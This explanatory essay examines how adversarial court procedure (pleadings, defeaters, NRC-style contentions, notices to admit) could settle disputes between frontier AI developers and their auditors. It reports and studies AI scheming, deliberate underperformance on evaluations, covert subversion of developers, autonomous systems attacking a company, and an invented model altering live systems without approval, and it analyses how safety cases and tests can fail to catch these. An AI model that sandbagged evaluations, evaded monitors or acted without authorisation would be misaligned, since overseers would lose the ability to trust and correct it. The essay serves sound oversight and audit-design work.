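# Adversarial procedural rules for disputes between AI developers and auditors

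## What developers and auditors disagree about, and what court procedure offers

Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries settle disputes by adversarial procedure, in which the opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral person decides. Rules govern each step, from how a party must state its case to who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Some of those rules might suit newer disputes between AI developers and auditors. Companies that build the most capable AI models now let outside auditors examine some of their safety claims, and the two sides do not always agree about what a model can do, how safe it is, what evidence the company must give the auditor, or what the auditor may publish.

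### The parties, and who pays

A developer, or lab, trains a frontier model and makes claims about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. An auditor is an outside body that tests such a model or checks the developer's claims. A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the developer. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, but they are closer to auditors because they have tested models by agreement with the companies. Their pre-release tests found problems that developers then fixed.

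Most of this auditing is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that only a few developers took part, and that they and their evaluators usually set the terms in confidential one-off contracts. In September 2026, after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The same month, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

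Actual arrangements followed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which outsiders work inside the company, named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

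Developers do not always pay their auditors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for its six-week pilot with OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR raised around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits in which the company under audit pays, citing Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when financial auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients.

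An auditor that refuses a fee still depends on the developer for future access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). Her account is second-hand, but the incentive is clear. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard for independent evaluation called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the standard can't address the use of future access as leverage, and that its employment check misses pending job offers. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces the members' ties to industry and to wealthy donors' charities. These arguments about incentives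 don't show that any particular auditor softened a finding, and METR has publicly disagreed with a company that gives it access.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators, Lost Coast Outpost reported. He left to a group of experts the harder question of whether the developers of the most powerful systems must accept embedded evaluators at all. The Assure Act, which was still a bill in December 2026, would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

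### Five kinds of dispute

Developers and auditors can disagree about at least five things, and each calls for a different sort of evidence.

1. What the developer claimed. A developer writes that its model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", and the auditor takes "meaningfully" to rule out far more than the developer had in mind.
2. What access the developer owed. Altman promised employee-like access, and in November safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilot fell far short of it.
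3. Whether a test result is valid. A developer reports low scores on "capture the flag" exercises (hacking contests on practice systems), and the auditor objects that they measure puzzle-solving and say little about real attacks.
4. What the result implies for safety. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.
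5. What the auditor may publish. Transluce has agreed not to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, so a worrying finding about one of them would stay out of its public report.

The first of these is harder than it looks, because it requires a claim specific enough to dispute. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that talk of "auditing" is therefore premature given the state of the science. There has been some progress since that post appeared in September. OpenAI's November plan for Apollo, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists four claims for Apollo to assess, including that training did not incentivise subversion (a model working covertly against its developer's intentions) and that models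 have not attempted it during internal use. The claim about internal use is close to something a court could try, but the one about training is still open to many readings because "incentivise" is imprecise.

The dispute over access is also partly a dispute over which promise counts. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the pre-approved list, and its frontier assurances lead described the access as deep. The critics have the stronger case that this is not employee-like access, since Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, writes that its own access is not comparable. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White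 House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge, and he thinks it plausible that the pilot does meet the accord.

### Checking an argument and testing a model

An auditor can check the developer's own work or do new work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the first "confirmation" and the second "robustness" in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

An auditor can confirm a developer's findings in several ways. The auditor may re-run the developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring, which can expose coding mistakes or results that depend on small changes of wording. This requires a nearly identical version of the model, and some results will still differ because frontier models don't give the same answer every time. The auditor may instead review the test design without running the test, asking for instance whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability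 to build a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. This review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. The broadest form of confirmation examines all the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, often in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

In a robustness assessment, the auditor chooses the methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. This kind of assessment usually requires more cooperation from the developer. OpenAI has given some testers early versions of models, with and without safety mitigations, and has let others read a model's reasoning traces, where they might spot the model deliberately underperforming.

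The two approaches support different conclusions. An auditor who finds a flaw in the developer's argument has shown that the claim lacks support, but the model may still be safe. Dangerous behaviour in the auditor's own test is evidence that the claim is false, though the developer can then dispute the test. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report falls between the two. METR criticised a case that Anthropic wrote, but it also had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data to check that case against.

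How much a reader should trust the outcome depends on how much the auditor had to take on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies fairly heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly to the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally and counts METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples.
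- AAL-2 brings more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risk across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 continues in the same direction, with the auditor taking fewer assumptions for granted. In January 2026 the authors judged it not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 is the level at which an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. They judged this out of reach too.

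The levels grade confidence in a finding but don't settle what happens when the developer thinks the finding is wrong. Under the paper's principle of procedural fairness, companies should get structured opportunities to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. This would deal with a misreported number, but it would do little for the disagreement between METR and Anthropic over whether agreed facts amounted to crossing a line. In that case, the auditor simply keeps its opinion. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that would discipline bad auditors and could revoke their accreditation. But none of the eight design principles or eight next steps in the paper's summary creates a forum for deciding a contested finding.

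### A civil claim from pleading to judgment

Courts routinely decide contested findings, and an ordinary claim is enough to show how they do it. Suppose a restaurant buys a walk-in refrigerator from a supplier whose brochure promises that the unit will stay below 5°C in a kitchen at 35°C. One August weekend the food spoils, and the restaurant sues for $9,000.

The case begins with a pleading, a formal written statement of what a party asserts, admits or denies. The restaurant has to set out the promise, the failure and the loss. In its own pleading, the supplier admits the sale and the promise, denies that the unit failed, and asserts that the kitchen staff left the door open. The sale and the promise are no longer in dispute, so nobody needs to bring evidence about the brochure. The supplier also can't blame a power cut for the first time at trial unless the judge lets it amend its pleading.

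The next step is disclosure, the duty to reveal relevant evidence to the other side, which Americans call discovery. The supplier hands over its service log, including the pages that weaken its case, and the restaurant hands over the staff messages about the door. If the supplier shredded the log after the claim arrived, the judge may draw an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion against a party because it withheld or destroyed evidence. Either side can also serve notices to shorten the trial. With a notice to admit, the restaurant demands that the supplier accept a fact, such as that the kitchen never got above 33°C, or bear the cost if the restaurant later proves it. With a notice to prove, the supplier requires the restaurant to prove that its invoice for the lost food is authentic.

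At trial the restaurant carries two burdens. The burden of production requires it to bring enough evidence for the court to consider an issue at all, and a restaurant with no temperature readings and no witnesses would fail there. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the issue undecided. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convinced the judge must be before finding a fact. In most civil claims it is "more likely than not". Suppose one engineer blames the compressor, another blames the door, and the judge finds them equally convincing. The restaurant loses because it has not shown that a faulty unit was the more likely cause, and the judge doesn't have to determine the actual cause. The judgment records the findings and reasons in case the restaurant wants to appeal.

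All of this is adversarial. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge would direct the gathering of evidence by choosing the engineer, calling for the service log and questioning the kitchen staff. French investigating judges work roughly this way in serious criminal cases. The adversarial method gives each side a motive to look for weaknesses in the other's evidence, but it works badly when one side has most of the money and nearly all of the information, as a developer usually does against an auditor. The inquisitorial method depends less on the parties and more on the competence and open-mindedness of one official. An audit is already somewhat inquisitorial, since the auditor investigates and then reaches a conclusion, but the auditor can't compel anyone to produce evidence. And once the developer disputes the report, the auditor has a position to defend and is no longer neutral.

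### Contracts and goodwill

No agreed procedure covers disputes between developers and auditors as a whole. The European Union has a detailed procedure, but only for cases between its regulator and a developer. OpenAI told NPR that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations. That statement gives AEF-1 a little less credit than it deserves, but it is fair with respect to disputes. Developers and auditors instead rely on contracts and a good deal of goodwill.

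Transluce has published the main terms of its contract with OpenAI. Instead of the disclosure used in the refrigerator case, Transluce may request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff members, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact person at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and it may act that way, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, and few litigants would let the other side's board decide their appeal.

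The auditors do have the right to complain in public. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. This loosely resembles an adverse inference, except that the public, rather than a judge, decides what to infer. How far either auditor can insist on what it publishes is open to negotiation.

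The public can draw an inference, but it can't compel disclosure. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, along with a warning from Nightingale researchers that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Even on evidence like that, one side would have lost the restaurant's case, but no rule settles whether an inconclusive audit counts for or against OpenAI's four claims.

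## Stating the claim and the challenge

An inconclusive audit can count for or against a claim only if someone has written the claim down clearly enough for an audit to contradict it. The safety case is the closest thing AI developers have to a pleading.

### The safety case as a pleading

A safety case contains claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, the evidence is a test result or a record, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Most claims rest on smaller claims, so authors usually draw the case as a tree with one top-level claim.

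*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method, which six British industries already used, to advanced AI. The developer argues that a system in a specific setting has less than a stated probability, such as 0.1%, of causing a catastrophe during a stated period. The developer first describes the system and the decision at stake, then breaks the claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe into concrete outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the server. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, assesses each part of the system alone, and finally assesses the harm that the parts could cause together.

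Google DeepMind published a case of this kind in May 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It deals with scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and its logic is short:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, which is roughly knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
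2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the premise about what a scheming model needs with published research and its own reasoning about threats. It supported the premise about Gemini with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, all of them proxies for the real ability. An auditor who disputes the conclusion has to explain what is wrong with a specific premise or piece of evidence, just as the other side must when answering a good pleading.

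A safety case includes reasons and evidence that a court would mostly hear after the pleadings, but unlike a pleading, it doesn't bind anyone. A developer can revise its safety case at any time without a judge's permission. It can also make two versions of the claim at once, where a court would make it choose one. For example, DeepMind's abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, but its diagram used "could not". The text also dealt only with harm through scheming, while the diagram covered any severe harm from a misaligned model.

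### Declaring the assumptions

Test results support a safety claim only with the help of assumptions that a developer may never write down. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. No regulator had adopted the idea when they wrote. They list three assumptions behind tests of an existing model:

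- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, so that a low score doesn't just reflect poor prompting or a model that held back.

They add seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear long enough before real danger for a scheduled test to catch them.

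Written out like this, each assumption becomes something an auditor can admit or deny. An auditor might accept the developer's list of threats and dispute only whether it got the best out of the model, which would save both sides a good deal of work. (Who has to prove a disputed assumption is a question about the burden of proof.)

The penalty Barnett and Thiergart propose is much harder to accept. They want development to stop if the developer provides no list of assumptions or justifies them inadequately. They also think that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, especially when the concern is a model acting on its own rather than a person misusing it. Taken literally, their rule would halt a lot of frontier development because of a defect in the paperwork. They would fairly answer that the paperwork only reveals a gap in knowledge. But a duty to declare assumptions is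 useful even without that penalty. Barnett and Thiergart also suggest a milder consequence, that without justified assumptions nobody should infer anything about a model beyond the specific tests. The developer could then still report its test results, but couldn't use them to support a broad conclusion.

### Defeaters, counter-cases and risk cases

An auditor who objects to one step of a safety case is raising a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from small drones. The safety case claims that the drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes." From this objection, the drone's maker can see which claim is in doubt and what evidence would help.

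A defeater can be a reason to think a claim is false or a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. An auditor raises the second kind by accepting every test score but arguing that the model might have underperformed on purpose. The developer can't answer that objection by restating the scores.

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, often without the reasoning behind them. They propose a standard card on which the challenger records who found the problem and how, the reasons and premises behind it, how serious it is, which component it affects and the conditions in which it applies. The card also keeps the replies, including rejected arguments. So far they have tried it on two cyber-physical systems and not on a language model, but little on it is specific to those systems. The entry for conditions matters most in a dispute.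 An auditor who writes that "the evaluations may not generalise", without naming a setting to which they don't generalise, is about as vague as a developer who writes that the model is safe.

A counter-case is more ambitious. The auditor argues for the opposite conclusion, with its own claims and evidence. Clymer and colleagues recommended something similar in 2024 under the name "risk case". A group of third-party experts would write one, and whoever decides about deployment would read it beside the developer's safety case, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". Clymer and colleagues worried that safety arguments often leave out important threats, and that an evaluator who reads only the developer's account may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave had raised a similar concern in his inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, and proposed replacing safety cases with risk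 cases.

Clymer and colleagues use the language of the courtroom, but their recommendation is less developed than that language suggests. They want several rounds of exchange and some discussion in person, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, where outside experts deliberate and vote. They also suggest that regulators fund the challengers, so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't set out what a risk case must contain, when the developer must reply or what happens if the two cases look equally good.

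### Six reviewers and one round

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried both defeaters and counter-cases on the Gemini case. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. There was one round and no other contact with DeepMind, which was less contact than METR had in its reviews of Anthropic's reports.

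The reviewers had to work out what the claim meant before they could assess it. DeepMind had not precisely defined "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". "Internal deployment" might have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. In a separate paper, DeepMind researchers had deliberately left the threshold for severe harm open because they believed society should decide which harms are severe. That is a respectable political view, but nobody can test a claim about severe harm without a threshold for it.

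So the reviewers wrote a definition themselves, which amounts to the auditor drafting part of the developer's pleading. They took severe harm to mean more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This turns out to be awkward for one of their own objections. Against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, they cite two accidents:

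- In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
- In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

Only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' standard. DeepMind could also have replied that its premise was about deliberate harm and that both of these cases were mistakes. The premise as worded isn't limited to deliberate harm, so the reviewers were entitled to make their point, but a second round would have shown whether any of it was still valid after that reply.

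Two team members then each went through one branch of the argument step by step before criticising the other's work. They listed about twenty defeaters, labelled each with the claim it challenged, and often suggested a repair. They suggested, for instance, that DeepMind could fix the mismatch between the diagram and the text by narrowing the top-level claim or adding arguments to cover the extra scope. Other defeaters concerned oversight that DeepMind had assumed without evidence, and human comparison scores that came from very few people.

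DeepMind's own paper had already noted about half of these problems, which would be admissions in a lawsuit. DeepMind maintained that its safety case would still hold in the near future, but Barrett and colleagues object that it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. In their view, a case with unresolved defeaters and no such explanation is incomplete and can't support a deployment decision. The principle is sound, but a procedure that applied it bluntly would punish candour, because a developer that didn't disclose its noisy human scores might look better than one that did. Barrett and colleagues also worry that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases at all.

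They also wrote three counter-cases:

- *The tests don't justify the conclusion.* Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support, and that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance.
- *Human oversight carries too much weight.* DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work or with what authority. It compared the model to an employee under supervision without showing that the comparison holds.
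- *Testing the product isn't enough.* Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also examine the organisation, including how it controls changes to the product, whether its test equipment is trustworthy and who can stop a release.

All of these support the conclusion that the safety case doesn't justify its claim in the strong form DeepMind gave it. None is meant to show that severe harm will occur. In the same way, a defendant can deny a claim without bringing a counterclaim. A risk case for actual danger would need evidence of that danger, which a team working from published papers was unlikely to have.

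One argument in the counter-case about tests applies far beyond Gemini. Safety engineers often want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and Barrett and colleagues hold that no known method can demonstrate this just by observing a system's behaviour. If they are right, almost any safety case that relies mainly on behavioural tests fails. Arguing the point again with each developer would be wasteful, and a standing forum could decide it once and apply the answer to everyone.

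Barrett and colleagues also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document to make a deployment decision or had meant it as exploratory research, though they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. DeepMind could have clarified this in one sentence. If the document was research, several of the objections would matter much less.

Many of the gaps were obvious to Barrett and colleagues on first reading. They write that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing material, such as the full risk analysis and a description of the system. Instead they spent time producing their own versions. Courts can similarly reject a defective pleading or order a party to supply details. Early rejection would have saved some of the four person-months, but not all of the work was wasted, because reviewers who analyse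 the risks before seeing the developer's analysis are less likely to inherit its blind spots. The public would also have learned nothing about Gemini from a rejection for vagueness. A better rule might give the developer a week or two to repair its claim while the reviewers continue with the parts that are already clear.

### Which challenges deserve an answer

A developer that receives twenty defeaters and three counter-cases may reasonably ask which of them it has to answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a rule for this. An outsider who wants a hearing on a licence must show that the proceeding could affect its interests and file at least one admissible "contention". In *Nat'l Whistleblower Center v. Nuclear Reg. Comm'n* (2000), the D.C. Circuit described a contention as a specific issue of law or fact that the outsider wants adjudicated.

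The tests for a contention are in section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's regulations. In the July 2026 text, from eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* in the government's online edition, the challenger in an ordinary licensing case has to:

1. state the specific issue of law or fact;
2. briefly explain the basis for raising it;
3. show that it falls within the scope of the proceeding;
4. show that it is material to a finding the NRC must make;
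5. set out the supporting facts or expert opinions, with references to the sources;
6. show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by citing the disputed parts of the application and giving reasons, or by identifying required information that the application leaves out.

This list would separate strong objections from weak ones fairly well in the Gemini review. The objection that nine of eleven tests repeat one task would pass easily because it is specific, cites the developer's own document and bears directly on the conclusion. A one-line defeater in the same review, that a pass mark "may be too low because it was set arbitrarily", would probably fail as it stands because it doesn't show that a different mark would have changed the result.

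The NRC's stricter test does make hearings more focused, which is why the Commission adopted it. Hearings had taken on more issues after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to a 2013 NRC memorandum, the Commission added the requirements for supporting facts and a genuine dispute to prevent "intervention abuses".

Admissibility thresholds disadvantage challengers. In *Beyond Nuclear v NRC* (2024), environmental groups and a company called Fasken had filed numerous contentions against a storage facility for spent nuclear fuel in New Mexico. The licensing board found them all inadmissible and held no hearing, and the court left that outcome in place. The case shows that a threshold can end a dispute before anyone examines the evidence, even when the challengers include an organisation as experienced as the Sierra Club, though it doesn't prove that the board excluded a good objection.

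Someone contesting a reactor can usually cite the applicant's safety and environmental reports, but an outsider contesting an AI model may have only a blog post and a table of scores. If the rule required challengers to cite specific passages of the developer's safety case, the developer could defeat every challenge by not publishing it.

The nuclear rules contain three partial remedies. Would-be parties can request certain sensitive information before they file. They can also raise a new contention after the deadline if it relies on materially different information that wasn't available earlier, provided they act promptly. The most useful remedy for an outsider is the "contention of omission", which objects to what an application leaves out. In August 2008, the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board admitted one in part from the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, which complained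 that the power company Dominion had not explained how it would manage low-level radioactive waste without an offsite disposal facility. The Board rejected the League's other seven contentions.

A contention of omission, which objects that an application left something out, works only if a rule specifies what the application must contain. AI has no settled list of required contents, but two drafts exist. Barrett and colleagues want every safety case to identify the decision it supports, the exact system version, the deployment setting, the known defeaters and the changes that would invalidate it. Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions could be added to the same list. An outsider with no access could then object that an item was missing. An auditor working inside the company could fairly be required to meet the full six-part test, at least on the material it had seen.

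The NRC has recently moved toward procedures that would suit AI disputes less well. In March 2026, its *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed that challengers put more of their case into their first filings and that all parties do less discovery. The law firm Pillsbury judged that the proposal did not materially alter the test for contentions. The NRC published the final rule on 3 November, to take effect 30 days later. Under the rule, hearings begin as soon as practicable after a contention is admitted, without waiting for the NRC's staff to finish their review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Gayed's *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (2026) reports that the stage at which the parties present evidence, which has run to nine months or longer, should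 now take about 3.5 to 4.5 months.

Speed would help AI auditors too, since a model may be obsolete within a year. But the NRC justified less discovery by pointing out that technology has made information more widely available. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI, where the developer holds most of the evidence privately.

### Rewriting "the model is safe to deploy"

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful template for the developer's side. Under the proposal, researchers submitting papers to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, would list every safety claim and state which checkpoint (saved version of the model) they tested, in what environment, with which other components running and with what uncertainty. If they couldn't show their evidence even to confidential reviewers, they would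 have to narrow the claim. Drafting to this standard takes care. In one of the paper's invented sample claims, safety training "reduces refusal-rate" from 71% to 94%, which is an increase.

Their template doesn't include an expiry date, which a safety case needs. DeepMind's safety case covered the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but it had no measurable test for when the case lapsed. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer was meanwhile working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because those abilities make a product more useful.

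The table below shows an invented example in which a developer narrows "The model is safe to deploy" to a claim about a coding assistant and one specific harm, and an auditor answers it line by line.

| | Developer's claim | Auditor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model K, checkpoint 3.1, with the tools and monitors listed in Annex A. | Admits. |
| Setting | 400 of the developer's engineers will use it to write code from 1 February 2027. | Admits, but the claim omits who approves changes to live systems and how many changes each approver handles in an hour. Asks for both. |
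| Harm | The model alters a live system without an authorised person's approval. | Admits that this is a relevant harm. Notes that the developer has pleaded no other. |
| Threshold | This will happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. | Denies. The evidence is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 670. The developer should run 1,000 more tasks or claim 1 in 600. |
| Evidence | The model made no unapproved change in 2,000 test tasks on a copy of the company's systems. | Admits the result. |
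| Assumption | The test tasks resemble the engineers' real work. | Denies. Section 4 of the test report describes single sessions, but the engineers' version will keep its memory for weeks. The developer should test with memory or exclude it from the claim. |
| Expiry | 30 April 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the checkpoint, tools or permissions. | Admits. |

The objection to the threshold relies on a standard statistical result. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. For 2,000 tasks that bound is 0.15%, which is too high to support the developer's claim of less than 0.1%.

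The precise claim covers only one harm, whereas "safe to deploy" covered every harm, so a developer could plead only the harms that are easy to test. To prevent this, the developer would have to file a similar claim for each serious harm in its risk analysis and list the harms it left out, so that an auditor could challenge the omissions. Even so, the exchange leaves much less to argue about. If the developer runs another 1,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit drops to just under 0.1%, and the parties would still have to argue about only the model's memory, the approvers and the harms that nobody has pleaded.

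## Admitting, proving and re-testing disputed facts

Before the auditor in that example could safely admit that Model K made no unapproved change in 2,000 test tasks, it would have to accept that the developer ran checkpoint 3.1 and not an earlier one, kept every transcript, and graded them correctly. In an English court, a party could settle facts like these with the notices to admit and to prove from the refrigerator case.

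### Two notices and two kinds of silence

Rule 32.18 of England's Civil Procedure Rules, published by the Ministry of Justice, lets a party serve a notice requiring the other side to admit specified facts or a specified part of the case, at least 21 days before trial. The rule contains no penalty for refusing, but a judge can consider an unreasonable refusal when deciding who pays the costs. It also sets no deadline for a reply, as the law firm LEXLAW points out. LEXLAW quotes a 2018 judgment, *Glaxo v Sandoz*, which held that nobody should force a defendant to admit facts, but that the court has broad case-management powers it can use instead.

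According to *Notices to Admit*, a June 2026 post by the barrister Gordon Exall, a party that ignores the notice admits nothing. In 2019 he mentioned that someone on Twitter, who hadn't seen one of these notices for a long time, had asked whether they were still available. That's only one person's impression, but the notices are easy to forget about because the other side can ignore them.

Under rule 32.19, a party that receives a document in disclosure automatically admits that the document is authentic unless the party serves a notice to prove it. The deadline for the notice is the last date for serving witness statements or seven days after disclosure, whichever is later. Most documents are what they appear to be, so the rule saves a lot of time by not requiring a witness for each one.

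A party can also be held to an automatic admission it didn't mean to make. Dean (2025), in *The Dekagram*, describes *Ndungu v SPG Ltd*, in which the claimant alleged that the defendant had forged or falsely altered an email and the minutes of three meetings. The claimant had neither served a notice to prove nor pleaded forgery. The judge held the claimant to the automatic admission for two of the documents, then considered and rejected the other two allegations. An auditor who suspects that a developer has edited its logs should therefore say so early. But a notice to prove doesn't have to allege fraud. Dean quotes another judge's remark that the "concept of authenticity is broad" and covers more than doctored documents, so an auditor could use a notice to ask a developer to show that a log came from the run it describes.

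Under Rule 32.18, only the party that served the notice can use an admission made in response, and only in the same proceedings. A developer might be willing to admit to an auditor that a safety monitor was off for two days, but not if anyone who might sue could rely on the admission. An audit contract could set the same limits for the developer and the auditor, but it couldn't bind outsiders who read the admission in a published report, so the parties would also have to agree on whether to publish the admission.

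### Requests for admission in the United States

American federal courts use a single procedure, the request for admission, for both facts and documents. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 36. Requests for Admission*, worded much like the federal rule of the same number, allows requests about facts, opinions, the application of law to fact and the genuineness of documents. The requesting party must state each matter separately, and the other side admits any matter it doesn't respond to within 30 days. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Notice to Admit* form allows only 14 days.

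Under the American rule, an admitted matter is also "conclusively established" unless the court lets the party withdraw or amend the admission (Legal Information Institute, *Rule 36. Requests for Admission*, 2018). If an answer doesn't comply with the rule, the court can order a better one or treat the matter as admitted.

Under Rule 37(c)(2), if a party fails to admit something that the other side later proves, the other side can ask the court to make that party pay the reasonable expenses of the proof, including lawyers' fees. The court must do so unless the request for admission was objectionable, the matter was of no substantial importance, the party had reasonable grounds to think it might win the point, or it had some other good reason for not admitting it.

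The exception for reasonable grounds would matter most in a dispute about AI. A developer that denies its tests understate the model's abilities could be wrong in good faith, and a penalty would only discourage it from arguing. It has no such excuse for wrongly denying that it ran a particular checkpoint, because it can look that up. So the costs rule suits facts about how someone ran a test much better than it suits scientific judgments about what the test means.

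### What to ask about an evaluation

For Model K, an auditor borrowing the American form might make four requests:

1. Admit that the developer ran all 2,000 tasks on checkpoint 3.1, the version its engineers will use.
2. Admit that the model had the instructions and tools listed in Annex A, and no others.
3. Admit that the folder contains a transcript of every task the developer started, including any that crashed or that it ran again.
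4. Admit that another AI model graded the transcripts using the instructions in Annex B, and that staff checked 100 of its grades.

A request to admit that "the evaluation was carried out properly" would be much less useful, because the developer could deny it over one misplaced file.

The request about missing transcripts is probably the most revealing. Suppose the developer answers that it started 2,060 tasks and left out 60 transcripts because the software crashed. The crashes may be innocent, but they might also have happened because the model altered a live system without permission. The auditor now knows to ask for those 60 transcripts, which is more useful than a plain admission or denial.

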